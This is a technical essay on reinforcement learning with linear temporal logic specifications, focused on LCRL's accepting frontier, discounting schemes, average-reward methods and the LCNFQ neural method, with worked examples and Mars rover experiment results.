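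The 2018 experiments could not have revealed either flaw, because each episode ended as soon as the agent received a positive reward, so it never had a second one to earn. The trained rover succeeded in 98% to 99% of its test trials. This explanation assumes that the program refilled the frontier between episodes, but the journal's printed Q-learning algorithm fills it only once, before the first episode. Under that algorithm, an episode that ended at moment 8 would leave the next one with {F₁} as its frontier, and a first visit to green would then earn nothing. The printed algorithm also never resets its step counter, so both omissions are probably mistakes in the printed version. Anyone who implements the method from the paper has to correct them.

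### When the frontier depends on history

LCRL stores the frontier T separately from the product state (s, q) and uses it only to compute the reward. This is harmless if the automaton's state determines the frontier. If it does not, the agent can take the same action in the same product state and reach the same next state, but receive r_p one time and nothing the next, and it cannot tell the two situations apart.

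Hasanbeig and colleagues claim in Proposition 1 of the journal paper that the frontier always depends only on the automaton's current state. For the cart, this is true of every state except the sink q₃. After each update, the frontier is {F₁, F₂} in q₀, {F₂} in q₁ and {F₁} in q₂. In q₃ it can vary, but no more reward can be earned there.

It is not true of every automaton, as a very small environment shows. Three cells lie in a row: yellow on the left, a neutral cell in the middle and green on the right. The agent starts in the middle and every move succeeds. The task is □◇y ∧ □◇g. The automaton has three states, one for each kind of cell, and simply moves to the state for the label it has just read. Its accepting sets are F₁, which contains the state for yellow, and F₂, which contains the state for green. It accepts exactly the right runs, but whenever the agent is in the middle cell the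 automaton is in its neutral state, and the frontier can be any of three sets:

| Last coloured cell | Frontier in the middle cell | Reward for moving left | Reward for moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | {F₁, F₂} | r_p | r_p |
| Yellow | {F₂} | 0 | r_p |
| Green | {F₁} | r_p | 0 |

A deterministic policy that depends only on the cell and the automaton's state always takes the same action in the middle cell. If that action is "right", the agent goes to green and back forever. It earns one reward and satisfies the specification with probability zero, although an agent that remembers where it came from could easily alternate.

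A policy that tosses a fair coin in the middle cell satisfies the formula, since with probability 1 it visits both ends infinitely often. It is slow, though, earning one reward every four steps on average, while an alternating agent earns one every two. The journal paper lets a policy choose at random between actions with exactly equal expected returns. That could help in a perfectly symmetric corridor, but learned estimates are seldom exactly equal. Randomising also suits continuous actions poorly. *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) notes that many advanced algorithms assume some deterministic policy can achieve the objective. One of them is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which LCRL uses for continuous actions.

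The proof of Proposition 1 wrongly infers that one part of the formula contains another from the order in which the run visits accepting sets. In LCRL's translation, each "always" part of the formula contributes one accepting set. Hasanbeig and colleagues list these parts so that a part contained in another comes before it. They then suppose that the automaton returns to the same state with a different frontier. They argue that some set later in the list must have dropped out, which would mean that a later part is contained in an earlier one, contradicting the order of the list. But a set drops out of the frontier when the run visits it, regardless of which parts contain others. In □◇y ∧ □◇g, for example, neither "always" part contains the other, and the agent can visit the regions in either order.

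Before training, one can easily check whether the claim holds for a particular automaton, without any knowledge of the environment. Starting from the pair (q₀, F), one follows the transitions for every possible set of labels, updates the frontier each time, and lists the pairs (q, T) reached. The claim holds if no state outside the rejecting sinks appears with two different frontiers.

Under the journal's rule, every automaton with a single accepting set passes because its frontier never changes. An automaton that remembers the latest region passes when there are two regions, as the cart's does, but fails when there are three. An agent that goes to region b first still has a and c left to visit, while one that goes to a and then b has only c left, so the reward for moving from b to a depends on what happened before b. A deterministic policy can still solve the task by visiting the three regions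 in a fixed cycle.

In one of the journal paper's experiments, the choice of automaton avoided the difficulty. A robot on a grid of 25 squares has to keep visiting regions A and B and never enter C. Two of the automaton's three states react only to B and the third only to A, so the automaton records which region the robot must reach next. The learned satisfaction probability was 0.994, compared with a true maximum of 1.

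LCRL's frontier failed when Oura and colleagues tested it on a task of the same form with their two-state automaton. Their robot moves among eight rooms connected by a corridor. It has to keep entering two of the rooms from the corridor and stay out of four others. The automaton has one live state, so it is in the same state every time the robot stands in the corridor. Q-learning with the accepting frontier produced a policy that did not satisfy the formula, and they explain that no deterministic policy on that product could have. They got the same result with accepting sets made of states, as in LCRL, so their use of accepting transitions did not cause the failure. They say that making the frontier method work here would require refining the automaton by hand.

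### Adding the frontier to the state

The remedy is to include the frontier in the policy's input. Oura and colleagues do this by adding a bit to their automaton for each accepting set. The bits form a vector that records which sets the run has already visited in the current round, and a transition from F_j earns r_p only if the bit for F_j was still 0. In the three-cell corridor, the vector depends on which end the agent visited last, so a deterministic policy can alternate between the ends.

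Since their reset also clears the bit for the set just visited, the rewards come at slightly different times from LCRL's. When the cart reaches green and completes a round, it earns r_p, and if it is still in green at the next step, it earns r_p again. This extra reward comes at most once per round, so parking still earns only a finite amount. Clearing that bit also means that a single accepting set needs no special condition.

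Oura and colleagues prove three results, all for environments with finitely many states. First, the automaton with vectors accepts exactly the same runs as the original, since the vector only records visits and blocks nothing. Second, in each group of product states where a run eventually settles under a fixed policy, either every accepting set keeps producing reward or none does. If some sets produced reward while another never did, their bits would become 1 and stay there, because the missing bit would prevent a reset, and they could not produce reward again. A policy that violates the formula therefore receives no reward once its run has settled. The third result, their main theorem, follows from this. If some deterministic policy on the product satisfies the formula and the discount factor is close enough to 1, any policy with the highest expected return satisfies it too. "Satisfies"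 here means with probability greater than zero, the weak standard of the 2018 papers. They leave maximising the probability to future work.

The embedded LDGBA is the same idea in LCRL's notation. In their motion-planning paper, Cai and colleagues use triples (s, q, T) as product states, so the state space is S × Q × 2^F, where 2^F is the set of all possible frontiers. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* includes a lemma that a run that keeps visiting all the original accepting sets also keeps visiting all the embedded ones, because T refills after every round.

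When T is empty and the agent next visits an accepting set F_j, the motion-planning paper resets T to F without F_j. If there is only one accepting set, T stays empty permanently, as it did under the 2018 rule. A program that rewards only visits to sets in T therefore needs the journal's extra condition here too.

The added memory enlarges the space the agent has to learn over. With f accepting sets, 2^f − 1 different vectors can occur, and each may need its own copy of the product. The usual alternative is to convert the automaton into one with a single accepting set. This fixes the order of visits in advance and needs only about f copies, one for each set the agent might be waiting to reach. Oura and colleagues put the ratio of the two counts at about (2^f − 1)/f.

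| Accepting sets | Copies with vectors | Copies with a fixed order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 102.3 |

Cai and colleagues say in the soft-constraint paper that recording the unvisited sets adds no computational complexity. This is fair for a single step, where the program updates one small set, but the learner still has to gather experience for each combination of state and frontier it meets. There are often far fewer of these combinations than S × Q × 2^F contains. In the three-cell corridor, that set has 36 elements, but the agent can reach only five, compared with three product states without the frontier.

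A fixed order also has a drawback, because the agent gets no reward for passing through a region that is not next in line. Oura and colleagues compared the two approaches in their corridor environment over 100 learning sessions of 1,000 episodes each. Both eventually produced a policy that satisfied the formula, but learning with vectors converged faster. The task had only two accepting sets, for which the vectors needed just 50% more space, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method would work with ten.

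## Discounting, and when the highest return means the highest chance of satisfaction

Under LCRL's frontier, a run receives rewards infinitely often exactly when it satisfies the formula. Infinitely many equal rewards add up to infinity, so a cart that is certain to shuttle forever and a cart that does so with probability one half would both have an infinite expected return. Discounting keeps the sums finite, but the policy with the highest discounted return may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

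### Why an ordinary discount factor misleads

Suppose a task gives a single reward of 1 on success and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One policy succeeds immediately with probability 0.6, so its return is 0.6. Another succeeds after four steps with probability 0.9, so its return is 0.9⁴ × 0.9 = 0.59. Maximizing return therefore selects the first policy, although it fails four times as often. With γ = 0.99, the second policy's return rises to 0.86, so the policy more likely to succeed also has the higher return.

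Raising γ does not always help. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example with two actions. Action A always leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every two steps. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a sink. With a reward of 1 per visit, the returns are 1/(1 − γ²) for A and α/(1 − γ) for B, so B has the higher return whenever α is greater than 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 this threshold is 0.503. The agent will therefore choose B for its more frequent rewards even when B has a 49% chance of permanent failure.

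Voloshin and colleagues state that B has the higher return for every γ if α is between one half and one. This is slightly too strong, because with α = 0.6, A has the higher return when γ is below two thirds. But their main point holds, since moving γ towards 1 makes the mistake more likely.

The cart can face the same choice. Suppose a careful policy takes 100 steps for each crossing and never lets the pole fall. A hasty policy takes 50 steps, but the pole falls during the first crossing with probability 0.2 (and never afterwards). The hasty policy's return is 0.8 × (1 + 1/γ⁵⁰) times the careful policy's. This factor is above 1.6 for every γ below 1, so no ordinary discount factor gives the careful policy the higher return.

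### Discounting only the rewarded steps

In the journal version of LCRL, Hasanbeig and colleagues let the discount factor depend on whether the agent has just earned a reward:

γ(s) = η if R(s, a) > 0, and 1 otherwise

Here η is a constant between 0 and 1, and steps without a reward add no discount. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by η and the third by η², however long the agent takes between them, so the careful cart is no longer penalized for being slow.

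This discount links the return to the satisfaction probability. If a run earns K rewards of size r_p, its return is

r_p (1 + η + η² + … + η^(K−1)) = r_p (1 − η^K) / (1 − η)

A run that satisfies the formula earns infinitely many rewards, so η^K vanishes and its return is r_p/(1 − η). A run that violates the formula earns only finitely many. Averaging over all the runs of a policy and multiplying by (1 − η)/r_p gives

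(1 − η) U / r_p = Pr(φ holds) + Pr(φ fails) × E( 1 − η^K | φ fails )

The last term is the error. It is never negative, so the left-hand side can overestimate the satisfaction probability but never underestimate it. For any fixed K, η^K approaches 1 as η approaches 1, and the error disappears. In the limit, therefore,

probability = (1 − η) × return / reward

Hasanbeig and colleagues state this as a corollary for the maximum satisfaction probability, written as an equation for any discount factor close enough to 1. At a fixed η, the equation is exact only if violating runs earn no reward. This holds for "eventually reach green", where a failed run never reaches the accepting state.

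The error can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose r_p is 1, and one policy always earns 20 rewards and then violates the formula, while another satisfies it with probability 0.8 and otherwise earns nothing.

| η | Return of the policy that always fails after 20 rewards | Return of the policy that succeeds with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 18.2 | 80 |

The ranking changes at η ≈ 0.923. Below that value, the learner prefers a policy that never satisfies the formula.

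Two details in the journal paper need correcting before anyone implements the rule. Its formula for the return discounts each reward by η to the power N(s), where N(s) is the number of rewards earned so far in state s. Taken literally, the formula keeps a separate count for each state. A cart that always arrives at the same two states would then have a return of roughly 2r_p/(1 − η) and an impossible satisfaction probability of about 2. The proof and the Q-learning update both use a single count of all the rewards in a run, so Hasanbeig and colleagues evidently mean that count.

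The other problem affects continuous states. When LCRL uses neural networks, it adds a random term to its rewards that makes even the zero rewards positive, so the printed rule applies η at every step, which is ordinary discounting. Ignoring the noise when choosing the discount would not work either, because undiscounted noise would add up without limit while the cart stood still. The printed algorithms for continuous states also use a constant γ where the finite-state algorithm has γ(s), although the paper's list of settings describes all the values as η. The preference for hasty policies may therefore persist in the experiments where the theory was supposed to remove it.

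### How close to 1 is close enough?

According to Theorem 1 of the journal paper, there is a discount factor close enough to 1 that every return-maximising policy on the product MDP also maximises the satisfaction probability. The proof compares two fixed policies as η approaches 1, but the best policy may change with η, so the argument also requires the number of policies to be finite. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies.

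With continuous actions, there may be no such discount factor. Suppose the agent first picks a number x between 0 and 1. If x is 0, it satisfies the formula with probability 0.8 and otherwise earns nothing. For any other x, it earns about 1/x rewards and then certainly fails. However close η is to 1, a small enough positive x gives a higher return than x = 0.

Even for finite environments, the theorem does not specify how large η has to be. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows what this depends on by turning the task into one of reaching a single extra state t. Each time the automaton takes an accepting transition, the run moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. The agent maximises its chance of reaching t. A run with K accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζ^K, so a run that satisfies the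 formula is certain to reach t.

LCRL estimates this quantity, with ζ in place of η. LCRL gives a discounted reward at each visit, whereas in Hahn and colleagues' method the agent receives a single reward when a random event ends the run. The average return is the same, but the random version gives a sparser signal. At ζ = 0.9999, the agent needs 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives its reward.

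Hahn and colleagues prove that a value ζ′ is high enough if

(1 − ζ′) × f_max < δ

Here f_max is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into a group of states that it never leaves, taken over all deterministic memoryless policies and starting states. The gap δ is the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the best of the others. If f_max is 1,000 and δ is 0.01, ζ′ has to exceed 0.99999. In an unknown environment the agent knows neither number, so it would have to learn both δ and how long policies can look successful before they fail.

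The threshold doesn't matter if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. That policy's normalised return (1 − η)U/r_p is exactly 1, and every policy that sometimes fails after finitely many rewards has a lower return. Any η between 0 and 1 then gives the right ranking, as Hahn and colleagues note for ζ. The best satisfaction probability is 1 in 19 of their 21 test models.

A learner can still choose the wrong policy there because its estimates are not exact. One of the 21 models offers a choice between two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends where the formula fails, while the other has none along the way but ends where the formula holds. Hahn and colleagues trained Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ and averaged five runs. At low values, the learner's estimates for the two chains were equal, so the resulting mixed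 policy satisfied the formula with probability one half. This happens because the failing chain's value is very close to 1 when ζ is low. With 20 accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, for example, it would be within a millionth of 1. At higher values of ζ, the learner chose the right chain, but its estimate for the failing chain fell to the true value of zero only at ζ = 0.9999.

Voloshin and colleagues put a number on the possible loss at a given discount factor. Their "eventual discounting" pays 1 for each visit to an accepting state and applies γ only at those visits, so it is LCRL's discount for an automaton with one accepting set. They define O_π as the expected number of accepting visits in the runs of policy π that violate the formula. If π_γ is a policy with the highest discounted return, then

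best possible probability − probability under π_γ ≤ 2 ln(1/γ) × sup O_π

where the supremum is over all policies. If no policy averages more than 20 visits before failing, the loss is at most 0.40 at γ = 0.99 and 0.04 at γ = 0.999.

This bound holds at a fixed γ, not only in the limit, but it requires the supremum to be finite. With randomised policies, the supremum can easily be infinite. For example, a policy that makes the cart drop the pole with probability ε after each crossing eventually fails with probability 1. It averages about 1/ε crossings before failing, and this average has no upper bound because ε can be arbitrarily small.

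The paper's inequalities give a more useful version of the bound. A policy's normalised return is never below its satisfaction probability, and π_γ has the highest return, so the best possible probability is at most the normalised return of π_γ. That return exceeds π_γ's own satisfaction probability by at most ln(1/γ) × O, where O is the count for π_γ alone. The loss is therefore at most ln(1/γ) × O, and a designer can estimate O by testing the learned policy. If its failed runs earn three rewards on average, the loss at γ = 0.99 is about 0.03 at most. This assumes that training found the policy with the highest return and that the tests were long enough to include late failures.

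A designer can also train again with a larger η and see whether the estimate changes. If each crossing has a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fall, the satisfaction probability is zero, but the normalised return is 0.91 at η = 0.99, 0.50 at 0.999 and 0.09 at 0.9999. If the estimate keeps dropping like this, failing runs are collecting many rewards. A stable estimate is weaker evidence, because the failures may come later.

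The journal experiments use values of η from 0.9 to 0.99. At 0.99, the cart's setting, a cart that was certain to fall after 500 crossings would have an estimated satisfaction probability of 0.993. In one of the frozen-lake tasks, where an agent crosses slippery ice, LCRL instead underestimates the probability, with an average estimate of 0.735 against a true maximum of 0.972. The discount can only raise an exact value, so this shortfall must come from incomplete learning.

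### When waiting costs nothing

A discount factor of 1 at unrewarded steps removes the agent's preference for haste. But if the agent can wait without risk, waiting one step and then going has the same return as going now, so it may choose to wait at every step and never go.

Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and two actions. Both actions lead back to the state, one by an accepting transition and the other by an ordinary one. Both have value 1, because the agent can always choose the accepting action next time. Their program therefore picks at random among the actions with the highest value, as LCRL's policies do. This works if the learner treats the two values as equal. If small errors make the ordinary action look slightly better, the agent chooses it forever.

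Q-learning can produce such errors by itself. Suppose a robot at a door can either wait or attempt a passage that succeeds half the time. After some lucky attempts, its estimate for the passage may be 0.8. The estimate for waiting moves towards the highest estimate at the door, so it also rises to 0.8. Further attempts bring the passage's estimate back down to 0.5, but the estimate for waiting stays at 0.8 because it is now the highest at the door. The robot then favours waiting, and more waiting will not correct the estimate.

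Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that, under the reduction to reachability, Q-learning cannot lower any values if they all start at 1. This happens because the Bellman equation, which sets a state's value equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, no longer has a single solution. For a cart parked in the middle of the track, the equation reduces to the value being equal to itself, which is true of every number.

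*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) analyses rewards with two discount factors and shows by example that the Bellman equation can have several solutions when one of the factors is 1. Requiring the value to be zero in every rejecting bottom strongly connected component restores uniqueness. Such a component is a group of non-accepting states that a run under the given policy, once inside, keeps revisiting and never leaves. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) studies the same kind of reward for dynamic programming, which repeats Bellman updates over all states, and treats this condition as both necessary and sufficient.

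LCRL's discount is also 1 at unrewarded steps, so the same condition applies to it. Setting the values to zero in the automaton's rejecting sinks is not enough, because a cart whose policy is to stay put is in a rejecting component even though its automaton state (q₀, q₁ or q₂) is not a sink. An agent that doesn't know the environment cannot list these components in advance. Starting every value at zero prevents errors from high starting values, but random outcomes can still create errors later, as in the example of the robot at the door.

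Bozkurt and colleagues avoid the problem by discounting unrewarded steps very slightly. They work with a single accepting set B and use

| State | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| In B | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| Not in B | 0 | γ |

Both discount factors are below 1 but approach it at different rates, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to zero, as it does when 1 − γ = (1 − γ_B)². The reward of 1 − γ_B scales the return so that it approximates a probability. For finite MDPs, Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every policy converges to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, and that for γ above some threshold, the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. Since γ is below 1, the Bellman equation has one solution, and Q-learning converges to it under the usual conditions.

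In exchange, slow policies lose some value again. If a policy is certain to satisfy the formula but spends n steps outside B between visits, its value at a state in B is

(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γⁿ)

Bozkurt and colleagues use γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. With these settings, the value is 0.99 for n = 10, 0.91 for n = 100 and 0.50 for n = 1,000, although the true probability is 1 in each case. The threshold for γ therefore depends on how long the task takes and how often failing policies earn rewards, neither of which the designer knows in advance.

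The next table shows the returns of the careful cart, the hasty cart and a third cart under the three kinds of discounting. The third cart crosses in 50 steps but always falls after 20 crossings. Each crossing earns one reward. The ordinary returns use r_p = 1, and the other two columns give normalised returns.

| Policy | True probability | Ordinary return, γ = 0.99 | Discount at rewards only, η = 0.99 | Paired discounts, 0.99 and 0.99999 |
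|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Hasty | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Falls after 20 crossings | 0 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Ordinary discounting reverses the correct order, while the other two methods preserve it. Paired discounts give the careful cart too low a value because its crossings take longer.

In one experiment, Bozkurt and colleagues tested a choice between speed and safety. A robot on a small grid had to reach and stay in one of several safe squares without entering an unsafe one. It moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe square. After 100,000 episodes, the learned policy took a longer route that reached a safe square with probability 1. In a second experiment, a robot had to keep checking on a baby, return to its charger and notify an adult if the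 baby woke. The product had 940 states, and Q-learning again found a policy that worked. Both environments were small and finite, and neither required the robot to go hundreds of steps between accepting visits.

### Long-run average rewards

Another approach does without a discount factor and maximises the average reward per step over an infinite run:

lim (1/N) × E( r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(N−1) ) as N → ∞

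With a fixed reward per accepting visit, this average has the same fault as ordinary discounting. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that accepts every ten steps in every run with one that accepts at every step in half its runs and fails in the rest. The averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so the policy with the lower chance of satisfaction ranks higher.

They also show that rewards based on a Rabin automaton can mislead an average-reward learner. An earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues gave each of the automaton's acceptance pairs its own reward. In the counterexample, an agent can go to either of two good cells and is certain to satisfy the formula if it stays in whichever one it reaches. Each pair rewards only one of the cells. When the two outcomes are equally likely, an agent that follows either reward leaves the unrewarded cell, risks entering a forbidden one, and reaches the rewarded cell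 with probability only two thirds.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) translates ω-regular objectives into average rewards. These objectives are all the properties that Büchi automata can express, including everything in LTL. The translation works because it uses a reward machine, which lets rewards depend on the run's history. A policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the objective.

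A simplified scheme shows why memory helps. Suppose the cart earns one point at each crossing for every step since the previous crossing. The careful cart earns 100 points every 100 steps and the hasty cart earns 50 every 50 steps, so a successful run averages one point per step at either speed, and a failed run averages zero. The expected average therefore equals the policy's satisfaction probability, which is 1 for the careful policy and 0.8 for the hasty one. The published translation has to work differently, because this scheme needs a counter that can grow without limit and a reward machine has finitely many states.

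The paper also gives an algorithm that learns optimal policies in the limit, and contrasts it with earlier reductions to discounted reward, which yield approximately optimal ones. The designer no longer has to guess a discount factor. However, a guarantee in the limit does not bound the policy's quality after any particular amount of training. A finite delay also does not change the average over an infinite run, so a cart that wastes its first million steps scores as well as one that starts immediately. The reward machine's memory also becomes part of the state, so the agent has more situations to learn about.

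*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) applies average-reward learning to continuing tasks, where the agent's experience is one unending run instead of many episodes. It uses "good-for-MDP" Büchi automata, whose choices an agent can make without lowering the best achievable satisfaction probability. It covers ω-regular objectives and also mean-payoff objectives, where the goal is a high long-run average of a numerical reward. This setting suits a machine that nobody can restart after every mistake. It is harder to reconcile with a rule like □¬u, because the cart's automaton stays in q₃ after the first fall, and without a restart the agent can learn nothing more about satisfying the formula.

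A designer can put the discount into the specification instead of changing the reward. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) uses a version of the logic in which fulfilling a requirement late can count for less than fulfilling it early. It outlines a learning algorithm that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability its result is close to the best possible. Because the discount is part of the specification, there is no undiscounted probability for it to distort. But the designer has to decide how much a delay matters, which plain LTL's "eventually" does not require.

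### When no policy can satisfy the formula

If every policy has zero probability of satisfying the formula, that probability can't be used to rank them, but the return usually still can. In an early version of the journal paper, Hasanbeig and colleagues called the resulting policy "best available". They later changed this to "closest", measured by the number of distinct accepting sets visited.

The claim is correct in the simple case where the environment is deterministic and one of the accepting sets is unreachable. The frontier then never resets, so each of the other sets gives a reward only on the first visit. The number of rewards equals the number of distinct sets visited, and the policy with the highest return visits as many as possible.

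It fails, or becomes unhelpful, when the agent can reach every set but cannot keep returning to all of them. For example, suppose a robot has to keep visiting stations a, b and c, and can take either a loop or a one-way slide. The loop passes a and b forever. The slide passes a, b and c once each and ends in a pit with no exit. With η = 0.99 and r_p = 1, the loop earns two rewards, for a return of 1.99, and the slide earns three, for a return of 2.97, so LCRL chooses the slide. By the published definition, the slide is closer to satisfaction because its runs visit three distinct sets. By the long-run standard in the proof, the loop scores two and the slide zero, so LCRL picks the worse policy. Most designers would presumably prefer the loop.

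The definition also does not cover how to compare policies when the same policy can have different outcomes on different runs. LCRL compares their expected returns. If one policy always visits one accepting set, and another visits three with probability 0.4 and none otherwise, their expected returns are 1 and 1.19. LCRL therefore chooses the second policy, even though it visits no accepting set 60% of the time.

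The number of accepting sets is also a poor measure of progress for many tasks. The automaton for "reach a, then b, then c" has one accepting set, which contains only the success state. If c can't be reached, every policy earns zero. By this measure, an agent that completes the first two stages is no closer to satisfying the task than one that never moves, and LCRL gets no reward for learning either stage. Different automata for the same formula can have different numbers of accepting sets, so which policy counts as closest may depend on the software that translates the formula.

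LCRL does better than its definition when the only obstacle is a small risk of falling on each crossing. Suppose a careful driving style leads to a fall once in 1,000 crossings on average, and a careless one once in 100. Both carts are certain to fall eventually, and both can visit yellow and green first, so counting distinct sets does not favour the careful style. The return does favour it, because it counts repeated rewards. At η = 0.99, the return is 91 for the careful style and 50 for the careless one. The long-run average reward is zero for both, because each cart makes only finitely many crossings in an infinite run.

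## Learning when states are continuous

The cart almost never returns to exactly the same position, speed and angle, so a table of Q-values would be huge, with each entry visited only once. A neural network can estimate values even for states the cart has never visited.

Correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but adjusting a network's weights to fit one new experience also changes its estimates for other states, often for the worse. Neural fitted Q-iteration, which Martin Riedmiller introduced in 2005, avoids this problem by storing all the experience and refitting the network to all of it at each update. Hasanbeig and colleagues adapted it to the product MDP as logically-constrained neural fitted Q-iteration (LCNFQ).

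### LCNFQ step by step

LCNFQ gathers experience first and learns from it afterwards. While the agent explores, the automaton tracks the labels, and after each action the program stores the pair (s, q), the action a, the reward r and the new pair (s′, q′). An episode ends when the agent earns r_p or reaches a step limit that the designer sets by hand.

Restarting at the first reward suits tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, but it would not suit the cart's task, which gives the first reward when the cart reaches yellow or green. If the automaton restarts along with the cart, the program never stores a sample from q₁ or q₂, so it has no data on what the cart should do next.

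The program then sorts the samples by automaton state. Each automaton state q has its own network B_q, with one hidden layer, which takes s and a as input and estimates Q((s, q), a). For every stored sample, the program computes a target from the current networks and adjusts B_q to reduce the squared error

L = ( B_q(s, a) − ( r + γ max B_q′(s′, a′) ) )²

where the maximum is over the actions a′. The adjustments follow Rprop, a training rule that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient.

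In the journal version, Hasanbeig and colleagues omit the inner brackets from the loss and print it as the square of Q − R + γ max Q, which reverses the sign of the last term. If the reward is zero, the next state is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the correct target is 0.9, but the printed loss is smallest at −0.9. An agent minimizing that loss would learn to avoid good states. The algorithm in the same paper computes the target correctly, so the error is probably only in the formula.

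When an action changes the automaton state, the training target for the old state's network comes from the new state's network. LCNFQ therefore trains the networks in reverse order, from those for accepting states back to the one for the start state. For "reach t₁, then t₂", the first-stage network learns from the second-stage network's newly updated values.

The gain from this reverse order is small. It saves one sweep through the networks for each change of automaton state along the route, but within a stage each sweep still carries value back only one step, apart from what the networks generalise. No such order exists for the cart, because q₁ and q₂ lead to each other. Training stops when the policy has not improved for some time.

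### Why each automaton state has its own network

A simpler design would use a single network with the automaton state as an extra input. Hasanbeig and colleagues tried encoding the state as an integer and as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. They report that both performed poorly, but give no figures.

Hasanbeig and colleagues' explanation in 2018 was that the codes let the network infer an order among the automaton states. This is a good objection to the integer code but does not apply to the one-hot code, where all states are equally far apart. The integer code places state 2 between states 1 and 3 even if the automaton has no such order. In the journal version, they say more generally that the network may infer relationships that conflict with the automaton's structure.

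For the one-hot code, shared weights are a more likely cause. In a network with one hidden layer, a hidden unit's output is

σ( w · (s, a) + b_q )

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The code changes only the threshold b_q, so the weights w are the same in every automaton state. The cart has to head for green in q₁ and for yellow in q₂, and both behaviours must use the same units. A large enough network can manage this by switching some units off in some states. Even so, training on samples from q₁ still alters weights that the network also uses in q₂.

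Separate networks avoid this interference, but they cannot share what they learn. An agent that has learned to balance the cart's pole on the way to green has to learn balancing again on the way to yellow. The number of networks also grows with the size of the automaton.

### Two maps of Mars

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested LCNFQ on a simulated rover that moves over satellite images of two Martian canyons, Melas Chasma (457 by 323 kilometres) and Coprates Chasma (323 by 215 kilometres). Both contain dark streaks that appear on slopes in warm seasons and may be signs of liquid water. Dots about 19 kilometres across mark these sites on the images and serve as targets. Very high ground is unsafe, and everything else is neutral.

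The rover lands at a random safe place. It can then go left, right, up or down, or stay. A move takes it a random distance of up to 2 kilometres in the chosen direction, and "stay" shifts it to a random point within 20 metres. The rover stops if it reaches the edge of the map. The discount factor is 0.9.

On Melas Chasma the rover has to visit one of the lower-risk targets on the right (t₁) and then one of the riskier targets on the left (t₂):

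◇(t₁ ∧ ◇t₂) ∧ □(t₂ → □t₂) ∧ □(u → □u)

On Coprates Chasma, where a dangerous slope crosses the middle of the map, it has to reach any target and remain there:

◇t ∧ □(t → □t) ∧ □(u → □u)

Both formulas forbid unsafe ground only indirectly. The last part of each requires a rover on unsafe ground to stay on unsafe ground forever, which describes a rover that cannot climb back. The other parts require the rover to end up permanently at a target, which is impossible once it is on unsafe ground because the labels don't overlap.

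Under the Melas formula, a rover that crosses a left-hand target before visiting a right-hand one fails at once, because it would have to remain at t₂ and could never visit t₁. The 2020 version of the task, ◇(t₁ ∧ ◇t₂) ∧ □¬u, drops this restriction.

Both 2018 formulas require the rover to stay at its final target, but Hasanbeig and colleagues treat the property as satisfied once the automaton reaches its accepting state. Training episodes also end there, so the rover is not trained to stay. Staying should be easy, because the dots are large and the rover can always head back towards the centre of one.

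### The competing methods

One competing method divides the map into Voronoi cells and runs Q-learning on them. Each cell has a centre and contains the points closer to that centre than to any other. The learner starts with a single centre at the landing site. When the rover reaches a point more than Δ from the nearest centre, that point becomes a new centre, so the map is finely divided only where the rover goes.

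The other competitor, fitted value iteration, estimates values at 100 evenly spread points for each automaton state. Elsewhere it averages those values, with weights that fall exponentially with distance. To update a point, it samples 25 possible next states for each action, averages their values and keeps the best average. This requires a simulator that can be started from any state, and LCNFQ does not need one.

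Both competitors keep separate estimates for each automaton state, just as LCNFQ does. All three methods used the formula, so the experiment compares ways of representing values and cannot show whether the formula helps. (Comparisons with learners that lack it come later, as do discretisations with proven error bounds.)

The table gives all the published results, which Hasanbeig and colleagues repeated in a 2019 conference abstract. The "implied steps" column, which is not in the published results, gives the n for which 0.9ⁿ equals the reported return.

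| Map | Method | Samples | Successes in 100 runs | Return | Implied steps | Training time (s) | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melas | LCNFQ | 7,168 | 99 | 0.0203 | 37.0 | 95.64 | 40 |
| Melas | Voronoi, Δ = 0.4 km | 27,886 | 99 | 0.0015 | 61.7 | 1,732.35 | 2,195 |
| Melas | Voronoi, Δ = 1.2 km | 7,996 | 97 | 0.0104 | 43.3 | 273.049 | 913 |
| Melas | Voronoi, Δ = 2 km | – | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
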